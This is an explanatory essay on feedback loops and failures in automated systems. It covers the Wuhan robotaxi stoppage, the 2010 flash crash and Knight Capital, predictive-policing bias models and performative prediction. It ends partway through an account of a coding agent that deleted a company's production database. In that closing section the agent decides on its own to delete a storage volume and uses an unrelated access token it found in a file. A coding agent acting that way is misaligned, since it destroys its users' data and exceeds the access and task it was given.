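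凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped on the spot, as they were programmed to do in that case. It names no source for this, and the police statement mentioned only "system failure", so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The article also says that emergency buttons in the cars failed to bring help and that one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police arrived. Other vehicles ran into the back of stopped cars. 김's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), a Korean newspaper article, also reports failed emergency calls and rear-end collisions.

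Stopping is a sensible default for a single car that can't work out how to proceed on a quiet street. On a fast road, a stopped car is an obstacle, and a shared server that can stop 100 cars together can create 100 obstacles within a short time. Passengers also seem to have lost their means of calling for help when they needed it, perhaps because the emergency buttons relied on the same connection as the cars.

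Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and most of the cars were still in car parks 100 days later. A draft of a mandatory Chinese national standard, completed in June for approval, would require a driverless car to respond reasonably using its own on-board system when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. That wording covers both a lost connection, as reported in Wuhan, and overloaded remote staff, as at Waymo.

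## Automated trading: feedback within seconds

Traders on an electronic exchange affect one another through a shared public stream of prices and trading volumes, much as the stalled taxis did through shared staff, servers and streets. Every trade changes that stream and other traders' programs react at once, so the effects of an order can reach the program that sent it within seconds.

Two accidents in US markets show how automated trading can go wrong. On 6 May 2010, a fund company's automated sale helped set off the flash crash, a market-wide fall and recovery. On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both programs followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data, so neither was AI in the current sense.

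The feedback works the same way for any automated output. A loop's gain depends on how strongly the output responds to the input and how strongly the market responds to the output. A neural network that sold more whenever volume rose would create the same loop as a one-line rule that did the same. The rule is easier to check because anyone can read it. Engineers have to test a trained network to find out how it responds, and its response may change when they retrain it.

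### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) puts the value of one contract at about $50,000 at the time. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance against a fall, because the contracts they sold bring a gain when the shares lose value. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account of the day, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

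By 2:30 that afternoon, New York time, news of Europe's debt crisis had already pushed prices down. The orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. These orders give a market slack because they absorb sales before the price moves. At 2:32 a fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. The joint report does not name the company. The New York Times, quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), identified it as Waddell & Reed and reported that Barclays Capital had supplied the trading program and the fund company had chosen its settings.

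The company set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Heavy trading usually means that many people are willing to buy, so selling a fixed share of the volume should not exceed what they will buy. The company had carried out an earlier sale of similar or larger size partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while on 6 May the program sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

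High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell all day and hold little for long, probably bought the first contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, showing the accounts on both sides. They classed only 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency, but those 16 accounted for 29 percent of the day's volume. As a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000 and had to resell most of what they bought.

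| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them; the price falls by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
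| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the morning's level; the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes its sale |
| 3:08 | The price is close to its level before the crash |

In total, the price fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes and rose 6.4 percent in the next 23.

In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts, largely by selling the same ones to one another. Volume surged, although hardly anyone was buying contracts to keep. The 9 percent rule counted all of that trading, which allowed the program to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts even though the high-frequency traders had bought only 200 more than they sold.

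The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. SPY fell by more than 6 percent in the four and a half minutes before the pause.

A separate crisis then developed in individual shares while the futures price was recovering. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. When the systems stopped, staff had to work out whether the prices were real or the data faulty, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened and they had not yet heard about it. Some firms resumed trading but offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew.

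Customers' orders to sell at any price were then matched with stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices that firms post because exchange rules require them to quote something. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

Stopping was prudent for each of these firms, much as it was for a single taxi that could not reach its remote staff. But the orders they withdrew were part of the market's slack, so each firm that stopped left fewer buyers for everyone still selling.

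### A model of the volume loop

A toy model isolates the loop between the program's sales and the volume that it followed. Suppose that other traders exchange 1,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does. Each minute, the program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, and other traders resell each of those contracts k times within the minute. The 9 percent is real and the other numbers are invented. If the program sells s(t) contracts in minute t, the total volume is 1,000 + (1 + k)s(t), and so

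s(t+1) = 0.09 × [1,000 + (1 + k)s(t)] = 90 + 0.09(1 + k)s(t).

Each extra contract sold in one minute leads to g = 0.09(1 + k) extra contracts sold in the next, where g is the loop gain. If g is below 1, sales settle at 90/(1 − g) contracts a minute.

| Resales (k) | Gain | Sales in minute 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 90 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 90 | 139 | 165 | 187 | 195 | 196 |
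| 12 | 1.17 | 90 | 195 | 319 | 631 | 2,015 | 11,703 |

Without resales, the program's own selling adds little to the volume it follows, and sales settle near 99 a minute. With five resales, they settle near 196. With 12, the gain exceeds 1 and sales never settle. The threshold is just above ten resales. At exactly ten, sales would climb for hours towards 9,000 a minute.

A sale of 75,000 contracts would take more than 12 hours in the first case and more than six in the second. In the third, the program would run out of contracts in the 21st minute. The real sale took 20 minutes, but the match is a coincidence, because actual trading was far heavier. Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate, on behalf of the company that runs the exchange, that about 1.6 million contracts were traded in the hour of the crash, or 27,000 a minute.

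The seller chooses the 9 percent, but k depends on how long other traders are willing to hold a contract, which is shorter when they are nervous. A company that tested the program on a calm day would measure a low gain and conclude that the rule was safe.

Nobody knows the real value of k. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume during the crash was about 14 times the sale. If the sale had caused all of that trading, k would have averaged 13 and the gain would have been about 1.3. But people would have traded heavily that afternoon anyway because of the news from Europe, so the true average was lower and may have been well below the threshold. The model also leaves out prices. A low enough price attracts buyers who keep what they buy, which reduces k and ends the spiral.

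A cap on sales per minute would also have ended the feedback. With a cap of 300, sales in the third case would have stopped growing in the third minute, because extra volume would no longer have led to extra selling.

### How far the sale caused the crash

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the joint report's focus on one customer. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the customer's 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the customer made less than 5 percent of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The customer sold more than half of the contracts while the price was rising.

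The company had an interest in defending its market, but the joint report's figures support the last point. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and sold the other 40,000 in the roughly six minutes afterwards. It sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. When enough buyers were present, even very fast selling did not push the price down.

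However, the share of total volume is a poor measure of the sale's effect, because much of the volume came from traders who quickly resold what they had bought. The strain on the market came from the gap between investors who were cutting their holdings and those who were adding to them. From 2:32 to 2:45, the first group sold more than 80,000 contracts net and the second bought about 50,000, which left a gap of about 30,000, smaller than the program's 35,000 contracts.

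This comparison shows how a sale of 1.3 percent of the day's volume could affect prices, but it does not show that prices would have stayed stable without the sale. Other investors sold more than 45,000 contracts in the same 13 minutes, and some may have been reacting to a fall that the program helped start.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They explained this by how these traders act when few orders remain at the best price. Suppose buyers want only 100 more contracts at 1,000 points. Fast traders sell those 100 first and immediately offer to buy at 999.75. If the price keeps falling, they buy the contracts back for less and make $1,250. If it does not, they can usually close the trade without a loss. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made about 34 percent of all purchases that accepted a waiting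 offer, but 58 percent of such purchases among the last 100 contracts before a price rise.

On a calm day, this makes a price change happen a few milliseconds sooner. The researchers argue that it also makes trading costlier for slower intermediaries, who respond by holding fewer contracts, which leaves the market less able to absorb a large sale. They could not measure that cost because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the first version of the paper appeared.

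In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues make a narrower claim: the fast traders did not significantly change their pattern of buying and selling as prices fell. If so, the market crash is closer to Perrow's system accident than either taxi stoppage or the Tempe crash. The selling program, the fast traders and the arbitrageurs all behaved much as intended, and the damage came from the combination. However, a fund company could have foreseen that a program set to ignore prices might sell at bad ones, which counts against calling the crash a system accident.

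The regulators based part of their joint report on an early draft of the Kirilenko study, so the two are not independent evidence. Kirilenko and colleagues warned that other researchers would probably never be able to check their results, because the account records are confidential.

According to the journal version, the market-data firm Nanex argued that the fund company's program never sent orders that would execute immediately, but the finance researchers Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders would. They also argued that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. That link carried the fall into shares, but it also brought buyers to the futures market, so if it broke, the looser coupling between the two markets would have made the fall in futures worse.

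In 2015, US authorities accused the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao of manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. CME Group (2015) replied that its own analysis and the regulators' had found that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the joint report, which begins the sequence of events in that market. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The evidence best fits Chilton's view, with the sale as a large shock to a market that had already lost much of its slack.

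### What circuit breakers do

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. The E-mini's version guards against cascades of stop orders. A stop order turns into a sale automatically once the price falls to a set level, and that sale can trigger further stop orders. If such a cascade would have moved the price by more than six index points, the exchange's computer paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading then restarted with an auction. CME Group says the market reopened three quarters of a point higher and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

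The pause did little to slow the fund company's program, since five seconds without trades barely reduces a minute's volume. It seems to have helped by letting buyers place orders before the next sale arrived. Five seconds is a long time for traders whose programs act in milliseconds. A single case can't establish that the pause caused the recovery, because buyers might have come anyway at so low a price. But the recovery followed the pause closely, and the earlier version of the Kirilenko study recommended more use of short pauses with coordinated reopenings.

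A circuit breaker adds delay to the loop, but it has to stop all participants together. The exchange's pause held back both buyers and sellers, whereas the share-trading firms' separate pauses removed buyers and left the sellers. The same problem arises between exchanges, because a halt on one sends sellers to another. CME Group asked regulators for uniform price limits and pauses across all markets, and for an end to stub quotes. Chilton wanted a standard system of brief halts, which he called "deep breath mechanisms". In the months after the crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers for every share in the S&P 500.

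Halts also do harm, because they prevent people who need to sell from selling and give traders who expect a halt a reason to sell before it starts, which can speed up the fall in prices. But an unnecessary five-second pause does far less harm than unnecessary hard braking in traffic, so an exchange can use a more sensitive trigger than a carmaker can.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's accident did not depend on feedback through the market. Knight's automated router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had filled each parent order. In the summer of 2012, Knight changed the router's software to support a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a setting attached to an order that determines which part of the software handles it. The flag had once activated a function that Knight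 no longer used but had never deleted.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman) reports that a technician failed to copy the new code to the eighth of the router's servers, and no other technician checked. When orders with the flag reached that server, they activated the old function. This function had once stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled, but Knight had since moved the code that counted filled shares and had never retested the function to check that it still stopped. The count had served as a corrective feedback loop, like a thermostat's, and without it the old function could not detect when the server had bought or sold enough.

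According to the SEC order against Knight Capital, the firm's router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, for more than 397 million shares, while processing 212 small customer orders. That is about 1,500 trades a second and 19,000 for each customer order. Advisor.ca reported that Knight was left with several billion dollars of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

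No feedback loop amplified the damage at Knight, so it grew roughly in proportion to how long the link stayed open. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so a cut-off after five minutes might have saved around $400 million. This estimate is rough because part of the loss came from closing the positions afterwards.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that referred to the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders arriving at those servers then activated the old function there too. As at Three Mile Island, people made the fault worse by intervening in a system they did not understand.

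This was a component failure accident by Perrow's standard. Missing a server is a foreseeable mistake, and Knight owned every part of the path from the router to the exchange, so it could have cut the connection at any moment. The fund company in 2010 could have stopped its own sale, but only the exchange could also pause the fast traders and the arbitrageurs.

A market-wide circuit breaker suits Knight's kind of fault less well. Knight's excess orders were spread over 154 stocks, and a firm can build up a ruinous position without moving any one price far enough to trigger a halt. A limit on the firm's total orders or holdings would have worked regardless of price movements. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards on its access to the market, and the firm paid $12 million to settle the charges. The case was the SEC's first under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). In *Knight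 Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advises other brokers that the case shows they need controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally.

### Trading programs that learn

In an April 2025 report on AI and financial stability, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models or data for AI-driven trading might take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also said a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. The committee presented both as risks to prepare for, and neither had caused a known crash.

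In the volume model, similarity between programs could greatly lower the value of k at which sales keep growing. If three funds each run the 9 percent program at the same time, together they sell 27 percent of the last minute's volume. The gain becomes 0.27(1 + k), and sales keep growing once k exceeds about 2.7. A fund that tested its program alone would put that threshold at just over 10. To find the real threshold, it would need to know what the other two funds were running, and competing firms have good reasons not to tell each other.

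## Predictive policing: feedback through a system's own data

Like trading programs, crime-forecasting software can affect its own later input. A police department uses the forecast to decide where to patrol. Officers on patrol record the incidents they come across, and those records become part of the data behind the next forecast. Trading programs react to one another within seconds, but this cycle takes at least a day, and the damage may build up over years.

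The best-known product of this kind was PredPol, which a US company of the same name sold. Its formula came from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. It gives each small area of a city a base rate μ and adds a boost for every past incident, which fades with time:

expected rate at time t = μ + Σ a·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here tᵢ is the time of a past incident, a is the size of the boost and ω is how quickly it fades. The software flags the areas with the highest expected rates, and officers give them extra attention the next day.

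The formula suits earthquakes better than crime because of how people collect the data. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes the explanation that "you have seismographs everywhere", so an earthquake gets recorded wherever it happens. Crime data depend partly on where police officers are, which the forecast helps decide. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, describes how a brief rise in crime or a poor forecast can start a feedback loop. The rise or forecast sends more police to an area, they discover more crime there, and the software keeps predicting crime there after the original cause has gone.

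Only some crime records depend on where police patrol. When a resident phones to report a burglary, it enters the data regardless of where officers are. Researchers therefore separate reported incidents from those that officers discover, and much of the dispute over predictive policing is about how much of the data is of each kind.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and combined it with a 2011 national health survey. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. In the police data, however, two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

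The researchers then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each part of the city. It mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

The researchers left feedback out of the first test by assuming that extra patrols would find no extra crime. In a second test, they added 20 percent to the recorded crime in each area the algorithm had flagged, and fed the enlarged records back to the algorithm the next day. The gap between its forecasts for flagged and unflagged areas grew wider than in the first test.

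PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group where Lum worked, explains that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered something to compare it with. It adds that the second test does not depend on the study's estimates of drug use. Even if the records had been representative at the start, the added incidents would have made them unrepresentative.

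This is correct, but the researchers assumed the 20 percent increase. The simulation shows what the algorithm would do if patrols found 20 percent more crime, and a field study would have to measure how much more they actually find.

### Two districts with equal crime

The result depends on the rule for sending patrols. In a small example, districts A and B have equal crime, but the police start with 60 recorded incidents from A and 40 from B. Each week they send out ten patrols, and each patrol records one incident wherever it goes.

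If the police divide patrols in proportion to the records, six go to A and four to B. The totals become 66 and 44, and the split stays at 60 to 40 in every later week. If they send all ten patrols to the district with more records, the totals become 70 and 40 after one week and 160 and 40 after ten. B gets no new records, although it has as much crime as A.

If patrols in A instead find 11 incidents for every 10 that the same number of patrols would find in B, dividing patrols in proportion to the records no longer keeps the split constant. A's records grow slightly faster, so it gets more patrols, and its share rises slowly towards 100 percent when it should be 52. The table shows A's share of the records, ignoring random variation.

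| Crime in A and B | Patrols | Records used | Start | Week 10 | Week 100 | Week 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | In proportion | All | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Equal | All to the higher district | All | 60% | 80% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 11 to 10 | In proportion | All | 60% | 62% | 65% | 70% |
| 11 to 10 | In proportion | Last week's only | 60% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the third row, A's share changes very slowly because each new week is a smaller part of a growing archive. After 1,000 weeks, or 19 years, it has reached only 70 percent. The share changes faster when the software drops old records, as in the last row. PredPol trained on a limited window of recent data. With a window of 180 days, A's share would take between four and a half and five years to go from 60 to 90 percent.

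*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved the general result with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for records from one district and black balls for records from the other. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

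With equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the urn's initial contents. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 of the other colour, the final share averages 60 percent and is usually within about five points of that. If it starts with 6 and 4, the typical deviation is about 15 points, so a few early incidents can permanently determine the split. With unequal rates, the urn eventually fills with one colour. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10 and 11 percent, and all patrols end up in the district with the 11 percent rate. The proof describes the outcome after unlimited time, and the table shows how long the urn can take to get close to it.

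The researchers also ran the urn model on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had only 7. Estimated drug use in the second area was about 64 percent of that in the first, so a fair division, in proportion to drug use, would have sent 61 percent of patrols to the first area. When the simulated police used only the incidents they discovered, they ended up sending every patrol to the first area.

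### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that filters the forecasting software's input and leaves the software unchanged. If the police send 90 percent of their patrols to a district, they should discard 90 percent of the incidents those patrols discover. In the example with equal crime, six incidents come from A and the police keep 40 percent, or 2.4. Four come from B and they keep 60 percent, which is also 2.4. The two districts then add equally to the records, and the split of patrols moves towards 50 to 50.

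The filter discards more than half of the week's data. The police could instead keep every incident and weight it in inverse proportion to its district's share of patrols, as survey statisticians do when they sample some groups more heavily than others. Both methods require the police to send some patrols to the district with the lower forecast, because otherwise they have no incidents from it to keep or weight.

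Ensign and colleagues ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, training the algorithm on the previous 180 days of data. The forecasts fluctuated around the correct split with the filter, but without it they varied wildly between runs and did not approach that split. The filter assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate in every district. If officers search people more readily in one district than in another, the filter corrects for the number of patrols but not for this difference in behavior.

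Reported incidents also stabilize the forecast, because they come from both districts wherever the officer goes. The urn model's formula gives the size of this effect. With true rates of 11 and 10, the first district should receive 52.4 percent of the patrols.

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Where the first district's share settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
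| 50% | 54% |

Even a modest proportion of residents' reports in the data prevents the runaway result if residents of both districts report crime equally readily. Ensign and colleagues stress that an error remains, and that it is larger when the true crime rates are further apart. Equal reporting is also doubtful. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites US government figures showing that victims reported less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, and that reporting rates differ by race and income. It also mentions a study in which New Yorkers made fewer calls to the city's 311 information line where police used more force. If calls about crime fall in the same way, patrols affect the reported incidents too.

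### When repeated retraining settles

Police forecasts are among the predictions that can change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives conditions under which repeated retraining on the resulting data will converge to a stable model.

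Let θ stand for the numbers that define the model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people observe after deploying it. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

The distance between two data distributions is the "earth mover's distance". If each distribution were a pile of soil, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

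Two more numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so when γ is large, error rises steeply on either side of the best model.

Suppose two versions of a model differ by a distance d. The data they lead to differ by at most εd. This changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, and with curvature of at least γ, the best-fitting model moves by at most βεd/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the gap between the two versions by no more than εβ/γ, which acts as an upper limit on the loop gain. If that factor is below 1, that is, if

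ε < γ/β,

the gap shrinks every time, and repeated retraining approaches a single stable model from any starting point. If ε is equal to or greater than γ/β, retraining may still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which it doesn't.

One of their examples, with larger numbers, fits policing well. Let θ(t) be the forecast of recorded incidents in a district in month t. Residents report 10 incidents whatever the police do, and for each incident in the forecast, patrols discover another ε. The department sets each new forecast equal to the last month's records:

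θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t).

If the department trains by minimising the squared error, β equals γ and the condition becomes ε < 1.

| ε | Forecast in successive months |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8, … approaching 20 |
| 1.1 | 0, 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4, … without limit |

A real department would run out of officers before the second forecast grew very large. The first forecast is stable and, by its own measure, perfectly accurate, since the department ends up forecasting 20 incidents and recording 20. But a district with the same crime and no forecast would record 10, so half of the 20 incidents are in the records only because of the forecast.

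Sending every patrol to the higher-ranked district violates the condition. When two districts are nearly level, one extra record moves all the patrols, so no finite ε limits the response.

Later papers loosen the requirements. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers cases where only part of the data responds to the model. If a share α does not respond, the condition becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), so when half of the data does not respond to the forecast, retraining settles at up to twice the sensitivity. This generalizes the way residents' reports help in the urn model. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can settle in a wider class of problems. However, simple averaging does little against self-reinforcing growth. With ε = 1.1, a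 forecast based on the average of the last two months still grows without limit, only more slowly.

The theorem is less useful for recommendation systems and language models, although both can change their own future data. A recommender learns from clicks on items it selected, and a language model may train on web pages that people wrote with help from an earlier model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. The loss of a large neural network generally lacks the minimum curvature that the theorem needs, so low sensitivity alone would not guarantee stability.

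Lum and Isaac describe one such loop in a search engine. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, and it over-predicted cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people attribute this to a change elsewhere in Google, whose software had begun to suggest flu-related searches to users who did not have flu. These suggestions added to the searches that Flu Trends counted.

### Why time to intervene may not help

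A police chief has months to notice that a forecast is going wrong, whereas the Tempe operator had seconds. But the forecasts look more accurate as the distortion grows. In the example with ε = 0.5, the error halves each month, from 10 incidents to 5 to 2.5, so an analyst who tracks accuracy would report an improvement. Under the rule that sends all patrols to district A, officers discover incidents only in A, as the software predicted.

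No single step in the feedback loop looks abnormal. Sending one more patrol to an area with a rising number of incidents is ordinary police work, and a person with a map might well do the same. Williams and Yampolskiy's condition for timely intervention is that operators can observe the relevant state of the system. The department does not meet that condition here, because the relevant state is crime that nobody recorded. To detect such crime, it needs data that its forecast does not influence, such as a survey of victims or a few patrols sent to randomly chosen places.

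Stopping the loop leaves the old records in place. After 100 weeks of sending all ten patrols to district A, the police have 1,060 records from A and 40 from B. If they then divide patrols equally and keep all their records, A's share of the records takes another 400 weeks to fall back to 60 percent. Deleting or reweighting the old records would be much quicker, but somebody must first recognise that those records are misleading.

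### Evidence from police departments

The best field evidence against a harmful effect comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, and were encouraged to patrol them when they had spare time. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a human analyst chose them on others, and the officers did not know which.

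The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. On the algorithm's days, total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes, but the researchers found that the higher crime rate there accounted for the increase.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of feedback. It compares the algorithm with analysts who may have had the same bias, and the researchers say that it cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with. Days using the algorithm's forecasts also alternated with days using the analysts' forecasts in the same divisions, so both could draw on any records that extra patrols added. The forecasts could therefore have drifted over the months without producing a difference between the algorithm and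 the analysts. The Markup (2021) describes the work as research by PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result.

The trial does support PredPol's choice of data. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from victims, so the extra arrests in its boxes could have little direct effect on the next forecast. An algorithm trained on arrests would have included all of them in its data. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be justified if a department forecasts arrests, or crimes for which enforcement is left to officers' discretion.

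Patrols may also prevent crime. If they reduce burglary, a high forecast leads to fewer recorded burglaries, which lowers the next forecast and makes the feedback corrective. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by 7.4 percent at the average level of patrol with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 percent with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

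In Plainfield, New Jersey, the feedback loop barely existed because officers ignored the forecasts. The Markup obtained 23,760 predictions from 2018 and found that officers had visited only 129 of the locations, which police officials attributed to coincidence. Fewer than 100 of the predictions for unvisited locations matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The software produced about 80 predictions a day for a city where the busiest day had 22 reported crimes. Such forecasts waste money, but they can distort crime records only if someone acts on them. None of the other 37 departments that The Markup asked could name an arrest resulting directly from a prediction, although this does not rule out effects on ordinary patrols.

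A newer simulation suggests that the feedback loop in a deployed system would be less regular than the urn model implies. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems in Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios, but could subside for a while and then grow again when the pattern of reported crime shifted. PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate on average than the other systems, but its bias tended to grow faster. A test lasting a few weeks could therefore favour the system that does worse over several years.

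The mathematics of the feedback loop is sound, but there is little field evidence for the loop. Nobody has shown a deployed forecast running away as the urn model does. The Los Angeles trial could not have detected a slow drift, and there was almost nothing to detect in Plainfield.

### What became of the software

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a company known for gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, ResourceRouter, but told The Markup that it had not bought any of the crime-prediction code. SoundThinking (2025) said that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled in 2024, without giving a number. Its announcement emphasises patrol management, such as showing officers warrants and gate codes on their phones, but also mentions directing officers to "focused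 patrol zones". Such zones can produce the same feedback, whether an algorithm or a commander draws them, if the department later uses the resulting records to draw new ones.

Opinion remains divided on forecasting where crime will occur. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank review from July 2026, calls the results mixed but the method promising if departments check that it works and add safeguards.

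Some agencies now forecast which people to stop. A September 2026 Techdirt article cites a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police, who pull drivers over without suspecting them of a specific crime. If the units train later forecasts on what police find in these stops, they will have no results for drivers who were not stopped, and nothing comparable to residents' calls to police to supply the missing data.

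## Coding agents: access to live databases and files

A coding agent can delete a company's records in seconds, without a feedback loop to amplify the mistake, whereas a police forecast distorts records over months or years.

A coding agent is a program built around a language model. A developer gives it a task in ordinary words, and it reads files, writes code and runs commands until the task is finished. The model produces only text. When part of that text has a certain format, the surrounding program treats it as an instruction, known as a tool call, and carries it out, for example by opening a file or sending a request to another company's server. Tool calls connect the model's output to the files and systems it acts on.

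Many requests need an access token, a long string of characters that a program sends instead of a username and password. The server checks the token but not who is using it, so any program that can read the token can do everything it allows.

Developers often have agents work in a staging environment, a copy of the service for trying out changes, while customers use a separate production environment. This protects customers' data only if nothing in staging gives access to production.

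### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, and it kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published his account the next day. A Railway employee, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave the company's version a few days later. Together they describe this sequence:

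1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it ran into login details that did not match.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
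4. It sent Railway a single request, which contained the token, the command to delete a volume and the volume's identification number.
5. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.
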